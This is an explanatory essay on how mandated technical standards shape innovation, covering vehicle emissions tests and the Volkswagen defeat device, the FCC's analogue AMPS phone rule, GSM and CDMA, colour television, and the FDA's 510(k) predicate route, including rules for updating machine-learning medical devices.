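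The discovery came from outside the government. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, for about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), to test three diesel cars on Californian roads. The team used a portable emissions measurement system, which rides in the car and samples its exhaust. One car also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

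California and the EPA pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests. The EPA made the case public on 18 September. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

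Volkswagen was an extreme case of a wider problem. When ICCT (2014) tested modern diesel cars on the road, mostly models for the European market, their nitrogen oxide emissions ranged from about the legal limit to about 25 times that. The best and worst cars used the same kind of equipment, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. The technology for clean diesels therefore existed, but the test gave manufacturers too little reason to make it work outside the laboratory.

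### Replacing the test

The revised federal emissions test took 12 to 14 years to go from order to full effect, depending on the vehicle. Congress gave the EPA 18 months from late 1990 to revise the procedure, but the agency took almost six years. Its final rule added two test cycles: US06, with high speeds and hard acceleration, and SC03, with a warm start and the air conditioning on. Manufacturers had to apply them to 40% of their cars and lighter trucks in model year 2000 and to all of them by 2002, while the heaviest pickups and vans in the programme had until 2004.

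The EPA has corrected the fuel economy figures on American window stickers, but not the ones it uses for compliance. Since model year 2008, it has used US06 and other extra test cycles to calculate the sticker figures. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* quotes an ICCT researcher who considered those figures very accurate on average. But the law Congress passed on fleet-wide fuel economy still requires the EPA to judge cars by the procedures it used for model year 1975, or by ones that give comparable results, so the agency cannot correct the compliance figures itself.

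Europe replaced the NEDC with the WLTP (Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure), which is longer and faster and leaves less room for favourable road loads. A United Nations group started work on it in the late 2000s and agreed on it in 2014. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later, about a decade after the work began. The ICCT's *From laboratory to road* series reported early figures in which official emissions averaged 21% higher under the WLTP than under the NEDC.

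Europe also added an on-road test for pollutants, which officials began to develop in 2011. It became binding for new models in 2017 and for nearly all new cars in 2019. The car carries portable instruments through town, country and motorway traffic, and no two trips are identical, so software cannot recognise the test by a fixed schedule. The rules still limit the temperature, altitude and driving style, and at first they allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

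### What the road tests fixed

On-road testing has had its largest effect on nitrogen oxides from European diesel cars. Independent measurements have found that models approved under it emit far less than the models just before them. It also makes cheating easier to catch. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and this testing led the agency to Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024) reports that the company had to recall more than 600,000 Ram pickups. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing.

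An on-road emissions test can still miss much of the driving that trucks do. The on-road check that the EPA introduced for truck engines in the 2000s counted only stretches at fairly high engine load, which excluded most slow city driving. Johnson, Scora and colleagues used the trucks' own sensors to estimate emissions from 72 diesel trucks in California, all with modern nitrogen oxide controls. They estimated that twelve emitted more than three times the standard.

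Carbon dioxide remains the weak point, because the European on-road test sets no limit for it. In 2017 the ICCT expected the WLTP to cut the gap between road and official figures roughly in half but warned, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported, that new loopholes could let it widen again. The council's later analysis of German fuel logs supports the warning. The gap was about 8% for cars new in 2018 and about 14% for those new in 2022.

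Since 2021 every new car in the EU has had to carry a meter that records its fuel use, which provides better data than volunteers' logs. The European Commission's first results, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because the official calculation assumes that owners charge the battery far more often than they do. In the law that set its carbon dioxide targets for 2025 and 2030, the EU asked the Commission to study whether to correct each manufacturer's average for its cars' real-world performance. The official test would then matter much less, because a carmaker would gain nothing from tuning its cars for the laboratory unless they also burned less fuel on the road.

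## What did mandated mobile phone and television standards lock in?

From the early 1980s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and the airwaves, required every American cellular carrier to use an analogue technology called AMPS (Advanced Mobile Phone Service), whereas carmakers could choose how to clean up their exhaust. Carriers had to support AMPS until 18 February 2008, when hardly anyone still used an analogue phone. Few rules come closer to a pure design standard, but this one held back digital phones less than its long life suggests.

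### One phone for the whole country

The FCC's *Public Mobile Services and Personal Communications Services* (2002), the order that eventually ended the rule, gives the original reasons for it. The FCC wanted subscribers to be able to roam, using their own phones on other companies' networks when they traveled, and to change carriers at home without buying a new phone. The second reason mattered because the FCC licensed only two carriers in each area and early phones were expensive. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, mention sets that cost about $3,000 at the beginning of the 1980s and were so heavy that people mounted them in cars.

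The standard was a technical bulletin of April 1981 that specified how a phone and a base station set up a call. Each carrier had 416 pairs of radio channels. It used 21 pairs for control signals, and each of the other 395 could carry one conversation at a time. Cells that are far enough apart can reuse the same channels, so a carrier could serve more customers by building smaller cells, but that was costly.

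Commercial AMPS service began in 1983 and grew faster than the industry had expected. By February 1988, according to *Evolution Toward Digital Cellular Network in the U.S* (1988), networks in major cities were quickly nearing capacity. Later that year the FCC allowed carriers to use other technologies on their frequencies, as long as they kept serving AMPS phones. No digital system was yet on sale in the United States, so requiring AMPS until then probably did customers little harm.

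The carriers' trade association, not the FCC, chose a successor to AMPS. Late in 1989 it voted unanimously for TDMA (time division multiple access), which gives each call its own time slot on a channel. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a few weeks later Qualcomm, then a San Diego start-up, approached the carrier PacTel with CDMA (code division multiple access). In CDMA many calls share one wide channel, and the receiver uses a code to pick out the right one. Qualcomm claimed that CDMA would fit 20 times as many callers onto the network as analogue, compared with three to seven times for TDMA.

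That was a sales pitch, but the technology worked, and the association's vote was not legally binding. If the FCC had asked the industry in 1989 which digital system to require, it would have said TDMA, much as the National Academy of Sciences would have recommended Honda's engine to Congress in 1973.

### The cost of a second network

By the mid-1990s carriers were running digital service alongside analogue. Section 22.901 of the FCC's rules let a cellular system use any technology that met general requirements, but required it to remain able to serve phones built to a named AMPS specification.

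The duty to keep analogue service used up radio spectrum. Gruber and Verboven put the capacity gain from digital technology at three to six times. Suppose a carrier kept 60 of its 395 channel pairs for analogue and carried three digital calls on each of the other 335. Each group of cells sharing the channels could then handle 60 + 335 × 3 = 1,065 calls at once, compared with 1,185 on an all-digital network. The carrier would lose 10% of its capacity, or 13% if the digital system carried six calls per channel. A carrier in a small town would barely notice, but one in a crowded city would have to build more cells to make up the loss.

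Carriers also had to pay for two networks, unlike their newer rivals. In December 1994 the FCC began auctioning new mobile phone frequencies without requiring a particular technology, so the buyers could go fully digital from the start. They built nationwide coverage because customers wanted it. Roaming no longer seemed to need a mandate, which removed the main reason for the AMPS rule.

In July 2002 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), President Bush's adviser on telecommunications policy, asked the FCC to phase out the rule. NTIA (2002) argued that the requirement "squanders spectrum capacity, constrains innovation, and creates marketplace inequities". The FCC largely agreed. It noted that 94% of Americans lived in places with at least three mobile operators, and in August it voted to end the requirement after five years.

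AMPS, the mandated analogue network, was still useful as a common fallback for the rival American digital systems. A phone made for one digital system did not work on another, so manufacturers sold handsets that switched to analogue wherever the customer's own system was missing. This probably helped newcomers such as CDMA to sell phones while their coverage was patchy.

There is little sign that the rule delayed digital service itself. In the mid-1990s an analyst told RCR Wireless that analogue capacity was not a problem in most markets (*Competition, Not Capacity, Is Motive for Move to Digital Cellular*). Carriers were going digital anyway, to cut running costs and keep up with new entrants. By 2002 digital subscribers outnumbered analogue ones by about three to one.

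The rule did delay the final move to an all-digital network. CommLawBlog's *FCC Grants Cellular Carrier a Waiver of Analog Carriage Requirement* (2007) describes how Corr Wireless, a small carrier with very few analogue-only customers left, persuaded the FCC that serving them until 2008 was getting in the way of better service for everyone else. The FCC let Corr stop early if it offered to move those customers to digital at no cost and certified that its coverage would not shrink.

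### The users who could not simply buy a new phone

The FCC gave the rule five more years mainly to help two groups. The first was people with hearing aids, many of whom could not use digital phones. An analogue phone transmits at a steady strength, but a digital phone's signal fluctuates, and a hearing aid can amplify the fluctuations as noise. The second was people whose phones could only call the emergency services. These were often old handsets that charities had given to elderly people or victims of domestic violence.

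The FCC said it would keep the rule past the deadline if hearing-aid-compatible devices were not available by then. Strauss (2002), *Summary of FCC's Report on Elimination of Analog Service*, a memorandum for researchers on accessible technology, quotes this commitment. The FCC reasoned that it gave the industry an incentive to find a solution, because carriers wanted to be rid of analogue.

It is doubtful how much the analogue network was still helping people with hearing aids. NTIA pointed out that analogue-only phones were already almost impossible to buy. Phones that could use both systems used digital wherever it was available, which was almost everywhere, so they caused the same interference. The rule required carriers to run the analogue network, but nobody had to make phones for it. The FCC later dealt with the problem more directly by requiring manufacturers and carriers to offer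 digital phones that worked with hearing aids.

AT&T Wireless thought five years was far too long. It argued that the law required the FCC to repeal a rule once competition had made it unnecessary. It also argued that the FCC could justify 30 months at most, because the FCC itself estimated that people replaced their phones every 18 to 30 months. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Public Mobile Services and Personal Communications Services* (2004). It replied that the estimate measured how soon owners gave up their phones, and that digital phones then needed more time to reach people who relied on donated ones.

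Phones were easy to phase out because people replace them so often, but other companies had built AMPS radios into products that last much longer. About 2.5 million cars had systems, such as General Motors' OnStar, that could call for help after a crash. The makers of these systems had chosen analogue because it worked everywhere, which it did partly because the FCC required it. They asked the FCC to consider that a car lasts ten years or more and that a new model takes years to design. The FCC answered that they had picked the technology themselves, and gave them the same five years as everyone else. According to the FCC's January 2008 consumer notice, *Analog-to-Digital Transition for Wireless Telephone Service*, OnStar could not upgrade analogue-only cars, which were generally older than the 2003 models. Their service stopped at the end of 2007.

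The last dispute over the AMPS sunset was about burglar alarms. Some alarms used an AMPS radio to contact the monitoring station, and in November 2006 the alarm industry asked for two more years. The industry said it still had 950,000 analogue radios to replace and time to replace only about 400,000, according to Security Sales & Integration's *FCC Denies AMPS Extension; Upholds 'Sunset' Date*. It then asked for nine extra months outside the largest cities.

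The FCC turned down both requests in 2007. It found that the industry had enough time and equipment to replace every radio that served as an alarm's main link (Federal Register, 2007). The industry had also made its own problem worse by generally fitting wireless alarms with analogue radios until the spring of 2006, more than three years after the FCC announced the end date.

The AMPS rule required a specific technology and outlived its purpose, and regulators took two decades to revise it. But it set only a minimum, so carriers were free to offer more, and they still adopted better technology. The lock-in was strongest among people who had never asked for the rule but had built products that relied on the service it guaranteed.

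### Europe reserves a band

In the 1980s, by contrast, most Western European countries had their own analogue systems, many of them incompatible with their neighbours', so subscribers often could not use their phones abroad. In 1982, European postal and telephone administrations set up a group to design a shared digital system, which became GSM (Global System for Mobile Communications).

In June 1987 the European Community adopted a directive, a law that member states must carry out through their own laws. It required them to reserve part of the 900 MHz band for a digital service by January 1991 and to plan for that service to take over the whole band as demand grew. The directive described a service, in practice GSM, that was built to a common specification and open to users from every member state.

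The directive alone did not oblige anyone to build a network. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, report that operators from 13 countries committed to building networks in a separate agreement in September 1987. Europe's GSM "mandate" thus combined a law about spectrum, a contract among mostly state-owned telephone companies, and a specification completed by a European standards body. The combination worked quickly, and Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, over a year before the FCC finished its first auction of the new digital frequencies.

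The FCC required American carriers to keep an old system but let them add new ones beside it. The European directive reserved the 900 MHz band for GSM but let operators develop GSM as they liked, and they later added packet data to it.

A European directive reserved the 900 MHz band for GSM, which became a problem once operators began building third-generation (3G) networks. European 3G started at around 2,100 MHz. Signals at 900 MHz travel farther and get into buildings better, so an operator needs fewer masts to cover the countryside. The European Commission proposed repealing the directive in 2007. In 2009 Parliament and the member states instead amended it to open the band to 3G, and later to other systems that could share it with GSM. Rural Europe therefore waited some years longer than necessary for cheap 3G coverage, although opening the band early without restrictions could have disrupted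 the GSM phones that most people still carried.

Europe had a problem similar to OnStar's. Since 2018, the EU has required new car models to carry a device that calls the emergency services after a serious crash. The original specifications relied on second- and third-generation mobile networks, which operators have since been shutting down.

### One standard or several?

Many observers called GSM a triumph for mandated standards and the American policy of letting carriers choose their own technology a failure. Economists have tried to check this by comparing countries.

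Gruber and Verboven used data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that mobile phones spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest when half of the potential users have one, and slowly again towards the end. If Y is the number of potential users and y the number who already have a phone, the curve follows

ln[y / (Y − y)] = a + bt

where t is time, a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, and b sets how fast adoption grows. If b is 0.5 a year, a country takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 50% of its potential users. If b is 0.6, it takes about 3.7 years. Gruber and Verboven set Y from each country's urbanisation and economic development, and estimated how policy on licences and standards affected the rest.

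They found that a single standard considerably sped up the spread of analogue phones. The evidence for digital phones pointed the same way, but their data stopped in 1997 and they thought it was too early to be sure.

The result is less conclusive than it appears, because countries with a single standard often had a single operator too. The study's counts for analogue networks are as follows.

| Countries with analogue networks | One standard | Several standards |
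|---|---|---|
| One operator | 83 | 5 |
| Competing operators | 22 | 8 |

Only 8 of 87 countries had several standards for digital networks. A lone operator has little need for a mandate to use one system, so the relevant comparison is between the 22 countries where operators competed on one standard and the 8 where they competed on several. The statistical model separates the effect of competition from that of standards, but it is based on few cases.

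Countries also launch new technologies at different times, which can distort the comparison. Researchers can observe prices and subscriber numbers only after launch, and policies that speed up the launch may also affect those outcomes. Koski and Kretschmer (2005) allowed for this in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, a study of second-generation mobile networks, and warned that ignoring it could bias the estimates substantially.

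Koski and Kretschmer found that countries with a single digital mobile standard launched service earlier and adopted it faster. But operators that shared a standard cut prices less aggressively than operators with rival standards. One plausible reason is that a company with its own standard gains more from recruiting customers early, because those customers make its network more valuable rather than every operator's.

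Gandal and colleagues questioned the theory behind the mandate but made no estimates of their own. A standard usually matters because people want to connect with one another, but a customer of a GSM network can call a customer of a CDMA network without knowing which system the other uses. Once networks connect their calls, the remaining benefits of a common standard are cheaper equipment and easier roaming, and good coverage can replace much of the roaming benefit. This also helps explain why Gruber and Verboven, by the time they wrote, had found no case of one system driving out the rest in countries that allowed several. The mobile phone market was much less like Arthur's example of drivers choosing a side of the road than theorists might have expected.

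CDMA is the best argument for allowing several standards. Europe had committed to GSM before Qualcomm proposed CDMA for mobile phones, so CDMA's early growth happened elsewhere. By 2003 it had about as much national coverage in the United States as its two main rivals, and Gandal and colleagues judged that CDMA networks had offered more and better data services than GSM. But a mandate can help a new technology as well as exclude one. South Korea's government made CDMA the country's only digital standard in the 1990s, which gave it a large early market.

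Europe's choice looked worse when 3G arrived. Qualcomm's new system, CDMA2000, was an easy upgrade for existing CDMA networks. Europe backed WCDMA, which also used codes to separate calls but was incompatible with every network then in use. At the end of January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues blamed Europe's decision on the voting rules of its standards body, which weighted each company's vote by its turnover in Europe and so favoured European manufacturers. They warned that locking operators into WCDMA might prove a very costly mistake.

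WCDMA equipment improved, the large base of GSM operators moved to it, and it became the more widely used of the two main 3G standards worldwide. But Europe's 3G networks used the code-based approach that its 2G policy had kept out, and that approach had succeeded commercially in countries outside the GSM agreement. Europe's lock-in lasted about a decade and was easy to leave partly because other countries had already tried the alternative.

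### The colour system that most sets could not show

The FCC had once required a standard that never caught on. In October 1950 it made a system developed by the broadcaster CBS the only one that American stations could use for commercial colour television. A wheel of red, green and blue filters spun in front of the camera, and another spun in front of the screen at home, so that viewers saw the three colours in quick succession. To prevent flicker, the system sent 144 partial pictures a second instead of the usual 60. To fit them into the same channel, it reduced the picture from 525 lines to 405.

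Without an adapter, existing black-and-white sets could not show programmes broadcast with this colour signal, even in black and white. RCA, the largest manufacturer of sets, designed a rival system to avoid the problem, but its colours were much worse in the FCC's tests.

The FCC knew that every new black-and-white set would make the change to colour harder. In September 1950 it offered to put off its decision if manufacturers would start building sets that could receive both kinds of signal, but they would not commit. RCA then sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the FCC in May 1951. CBS began regular colour broadcasts the next month, when almost no viewers had sets that could show them. CBS stopped in October after the government asked it to suspend production of colour sets to save materials for the Korean War.

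Meanwhile, the number of American households with a black-and-white set rose from about 10 million at the start of 1951 to about 20 million two years later. An industry committee, the NTSC (National Television System Committee), developed a better compatible system, which kept the ordinary black-and-white picture and put the colour information in a part of the signal that older sets ignored. CBS gave up on its own system in 1953, and that December the FCC replaced it with the NTSC's.

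The FCC's 1950 decision did not lock in the CBS colour system, because the system never acquired an installed base. Stations had to use it if they broadcast in colour, but they did not have to broadcast in colour, and manufacturers did not have to build the sets. David's conditions for lock-in worked against the mandated technology, since millions of viewers already owned incompatible sets. The wartime halt also kept CBS from building an audience. With a few more years of sales, the FCC might have found the decision harder to reverse, although most manufacturers had been unwilling to help.

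The compatible colour standard of 1953 lasted far longer. It had to work with existing sets, so it kept the 525 lines that the FCC had approved in 1941. Viewers did not have to replace their sets to keep watching, but full-power American stations went on broadcasting the 525-line standard until June 2009, a year after the analogue phone rule ended.

Gandal and colleagues note that Japan and Europe committed to a high-definition television standard very early, while the United States let rival systems compete first. The Japanese and European systems were partly or wholly analogue. In 1990 one of the American competitors proposed an all-digital system, and the FCC eventually adopted a digital standard.

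A 1986 European directive required broadcasters on high-power television satellites to use MAC, a new family of transmission standards meant to lead to high definition. In Britain, Sky avoided the requirement by renting space on Astra, a medium-power satellite that the directive did not cover, and began broadcasting in 1989 in PAL, the system British television sets already used. Its rival British Satellite Broadcasting followed the directive, launched more than a year later with MAC equipment, and had to merge with Sky before the end of 1990.

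## How has device approval tied new medical devices to old ones?

American law lets a manufacturer sell most new medical devices if they closely resemble one already on the market, so regulators judge the new device against the old one. A manufacturer with an unfamiliar design faces a longer and more expensive route to market. Unlike the FCC's analogue phone rule, the law does not name a technology.

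Before 1976 most devices reached patients without government review. That year Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sort every type of device into one of three classes. Makers of Class I devices, which carry little risk, generally only have to register with the agency. Makers of Class III devices, which carry the most risk and include artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, for which they submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

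Most Class II (moderate-risk) devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Congress created this shortcut because manufacturers could keep selling the devices they already sold in 1976, and a rival's near-copy would otherwise have needed trials that the original never faced. According to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, Congress intended the route as a short-term expedient while the FDA classified everything on the market. It is still the usual route fifty years later.

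### A chain of predicates

An FDA reviewer first checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. Since 1990 the FDA has been able to ask for clinical studies to settle this. A device with no suitable predicate goes into Class III by default, even if its risks are modest. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class through the De Novo procedure, and a device that is reclassified this way can be a predicate for others.

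Premarket approval costs firms far more than the 510(k) route. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, whose FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for premarket approval. Some of that gap exists because riskier devices need more testing under any system. But a firm might have two designs for the same job, one close to a predicate and one different enough to land in Class III. On these averages, if all other costs were the same, the unfamiliar design would have to earn $51 million more to be as profitable as the familiar one, before counting the delay.

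Once the FDA clears a device, the next manufacturer can cite it as a predicate. A device cleared today may therefore rest on one from 2020, which rested on one from 2012, and so on back to a device on sale before 1976. The FDA never systematically assessed whether those first devices were safe and effective, so each comparison can show only that a new device is about as good as its predicate.

Small losses can add up along the chain. Suppose a catheter works in 95% of patients, and manufacturers' tests cannot detect a difference of 2 percentage points or less. Five successors could each be 2 points worse than the last and still pass as equivalent, and the fifth would work in only 85% of patients. This is the worst case, since engineers usually try to improve on the previous product.

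A device's purpose can also change, as it did with surgical mesh. Surgeons had long used mesh to repair hernias. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a Boston Scientific sling for urinary incontinence, as equivalent to earlier meshes. In 1998 it cleared another incontinence sling, Ethicon's TVT, with ProteGen as a predicate. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen in 1999 because it was damaging surrounding tissue, but TVT's clearance remained in effect. The law disqualifies a predicate only if the FDA has taken it off the market for safety reasons or a court has ruled against it, and most recalls are voluntary.

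Trials supported TVT, and slings of its kind are still on sale. From 2002 the FDA also cleared meshes that surgeons implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, and many patients suffered pain and needed further operations. The agency moved those products to Class III in 2016 and in 2019 ordered the last manufacturers to stop selling them. Reviewers had not been able to tell from resemblance to an earlier mesh which of the two uses would go badly.

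### Does resemblance protect patients?

Supporters of the 510(k) route argue that it protects patients from untested new designs, because doctors know how familiar devices fail and manufacturers have usually fixed the worst faults. The Institute of Medicine partly agreed, writing that long clinical use gave at least some confidence in the devices on the market in 1976. It also said it saw no public health crisis from unsafe or ineffective devices.

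Evidence from Europe supports caution about new devices, although it concerns stricter testing than the 510(k) route requires. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American rules with the looser European ones and found signs that the extra American testing gave doctors valuable information about which products worked. In their economic model, which weighed better information against delay, American policy was about as strict as it should be. They thought Europe could gain from more testing.

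The argument for equivalence is weaker when the predicate was itself untested or had already performed poorly. A notorious example is the ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its manufacturer, DePuy, obtained clearance without a clinical trial, through a chain of predicates going back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had largely abandoned that design in the 1970s. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

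The 510(k) route was meant to be only a temporary option for hips like the ASR XL. The FDA had put metal-on-metal hips in Class III, but the law let Class III devices of a type sold before 1976 use the 510(k) route until the agency formally called for full applications. It did not do so for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, forty years after the law passed. A temporary exemption can last for decades if an agency has to take a laborious step to end it.

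### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. In 2011, the institute's committee reported that the route was not designed to do either. With some exceptions, the law requires a new device to match an earlier one, called its predicate, rather than be shown to be safe and effective. The committee concluded that the route could not become a proper safety check as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

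It is harder to say whether the route blocks new technology. In the financial years 2005 to 2007, about 15% of the decisions on Class II and Class III submissions involved devices with new technological features, and the FDA found 99.5% of those devices equivalent. That figure covers only submissions on which the FDA reached a decision, so it leaves out those that firms withdrew and designs that firms never submitted because they had no good predicate. The route may well let firms add new features to old devices while still discouraging them from developing new kinds of device.

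The committee concluded that the information needed to tell whether the route helps or hinders innovation did not exist. It also rejected the measure used in industry studies, speed to market compared with Europe, because a new device counts as an innovation only if it improves the quality or efficiency of health care, or access to it.

The committee recommended that Congress replace the 510(k) route with a system that checks Class II devices for safety and effectiveness before and after they go on sale. It did not design that system, since it thought the FDA first had to gather better information. It also did not recommend requiring premarket approval for every device.

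On the day the report appeared, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the agency did not want to abolish the 510(k) route. Endovascular Today's *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of 510(k) Process* (2011) reported that the agency would hold a public meeting to collect comments. Congress has not replaced the route.

### New yardsticks

In November 2018 the FDA announced that almost a fifth of the devices it was clearing through the 510(k) route relied on comparison with predicates more than ten years old, and said it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones.

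A newer predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so it does not necessarily meet a higher standard. In 2023 the FDA therefore published draft guidance asking manufacturers to consider a predicate's quality as well as its age. It suggested choosing predicates that had performed at least as well as expected and had no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The guidance was only advice, and the law still allowed manufacturers to cite weaker predicates.

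The FDA made a bigger change in 2019, when it let makers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria, such as set values for strength or flow rate, instead of testing their product directly against a predicate. This brought the rules closer to a performance standard. The first devices covered included urinary catheters, bone screws and spinal plates.

A manufacturer using the performance-criteria option still has to name a predicate to show that its device belongs to the type the criteria cover. The FDA bases the criteria on what devices already on sale can do, and it can write good criteria only for types of device it knows well. The option therefore helps a company that makes another bone screw but does little for the inventor of something that replaces screws.

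### The wait for being first

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016) found that the first high-risk device in a product category spent 34% longer in premarket approval, which does not require a predicate, than the first one to follow it. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second. She estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), the sample in an earlier draft of her study was 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007.

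Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with approval times. Some of the longest delays involved familiar technology in a new product category, she told The Washington Diplomat in *Too Slow or Too Sloppy*. The delays seem to arise because neither the FDA nor the manufacturer knows which studies will count as proof, rather than because reviewers need more time to understand a new technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, when the FDA published guidance on how it would judge nine kinds of device.

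This finding suggests that not having a fixed test can also cause problems. A car company that knows the emissions test in advance can tune its engine to it, but a device company that doesn't know what test it will face may wait half a year longer for approval, or leave the new category to another firm. Stern found that the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

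Stern's sample contains only devices that the FDA approved, so it leaves out those whose makers ran out of money before approval. Followers can learn from the pioneer's application as well as from the FDA's guidance. The agency may also issue guidance once it is already comfortable with a device, in which case approvals would have sped up somewhat anyway. Because all her devices went through premarket approval, she did not measure the effect of predicates. Her work still shows that reviewers favour familiar devices even where the law does not tell them to compare a device with an older one.

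Rogers studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved down from Class III to Class II on its own initiative between 1980 and 2015. Most of these devices could then use the 510(k) route. Rogers compared each type with similar ones that stayed in their class, with devices for the same ailments, and with types that the FDA moved only later. Rogers left out moves that manufacturers had requested, since a firm might file a petition just when it had a new product ready.

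After the change, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140% to more than 300% relative to the comparison groups. The average device type went from attracting about one firm new to the FDA every ten years to attracting about seven. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions most, by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the change, which makes it more plausible that the change caused the rise.

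Soft contact lenses were among the 12 types. The FDA moved daily-wear lenses to Class II in 1994, nearly ten years after deciding internally to do so, and Rogers credits the move with a breakthrough in lens design.

These results are good evidence that premarket approval discourages improvements to established devices, but they are little help in judging the 510(k) route itself. A device that moves from Class III to Class II no longer needs the trials and can cite a predicate instead, so the comparison could even count in favour of equivalence. The move from Class II to Class I is a more relevant test because it generally removes the need for a predicate. Patenting rose by about 62% after that move, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison, so it is weak evidence that the equivalence requirement was suppressing much invention.

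Rogers found patents by searching for words from the FDA's own descriptions of each type of device. That search could miss an invention that made a whole type of device unnecessary, because its patent might use none of those words. A predicate system seems most likely to discourage that kind of invention. Lee and colleagues' study of car patents was skewed towards the catalytic converter for a similar reason.

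After devices moved from Class III to Class II, serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently, although the study's preferred comparison suggested more hospitalisations. After devices moved to Class I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71%. Rogers thinks manufacturers took more care because they could no longer use FDA clearance to help them resist lawsuits, much as General Motors had used federal standard 208 against Patricia Wood. Large firms, which have more to lose in court, improved most.

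Rogers also estimates that moving device types from Class III to Class II tended to make newer types less safe but made types more than about 30 years old safer. This partly supports the case for review, since strict testing seems most useful while doctors and engineers are still discovering how a device fails. The 30-year figure is only a rough guide because it comes from few device types, all of which the FDA considered suitable for a lower class. Rogers estimates that more than 80% of the types still in Class III are over 30 years old.

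### Software that keeps changing

The 1976 system assumes that a device stays as it was when the FDA reviewed it. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This worked tolerably for artificial hips and catheters, which manufacturers redesign every few years. But makers of machine-learning software can improve it by retraining it on new examples, and some systems can keep learning while doctors use them.

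Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a median review time of 151 days for the 510(k) route. At that pace, if every retraining needed a new submission, a firm that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the last. The simplest way to avoid this is to lock the software, so that it stays the same even when its maker knows how to improve it.

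The software fit into the predicate system more easily when it was first reviewed. Of the 168 devices, 159 went through the 510(k) route. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, but more than a third of the predicates did not use machine learning. The nine devices that went through De Novo took a median of 372 days, about two and a half times as long as the 510(k) devices. They were probably harder cases, so the missing predicate does not explain all of the difference.

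In April 2019 the FDA proposed approving future changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer would submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and could then make the changes in the plan without seeking approval again. Congress made this law in December 2022 through section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law covers any device that goes through premarket approval or the 510(k) route, although the FDA issued detailed guidance for AI first.

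FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes and the performance the changed device should reach. The second, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and what results would make the update acceptable. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

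The maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from two more brands of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of bleeds on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The impact assessment would have to consider whether the program might get worse on the old scanners while it improved on the new ones. If the maker later wanted the program to look for tumours as well, the plan would not cover the change, because it would alter the program's intended use.

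The FDA issued its guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The guidance sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In August 2024 the agency published draft guidance that applies the same approach to devices without AI (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*).

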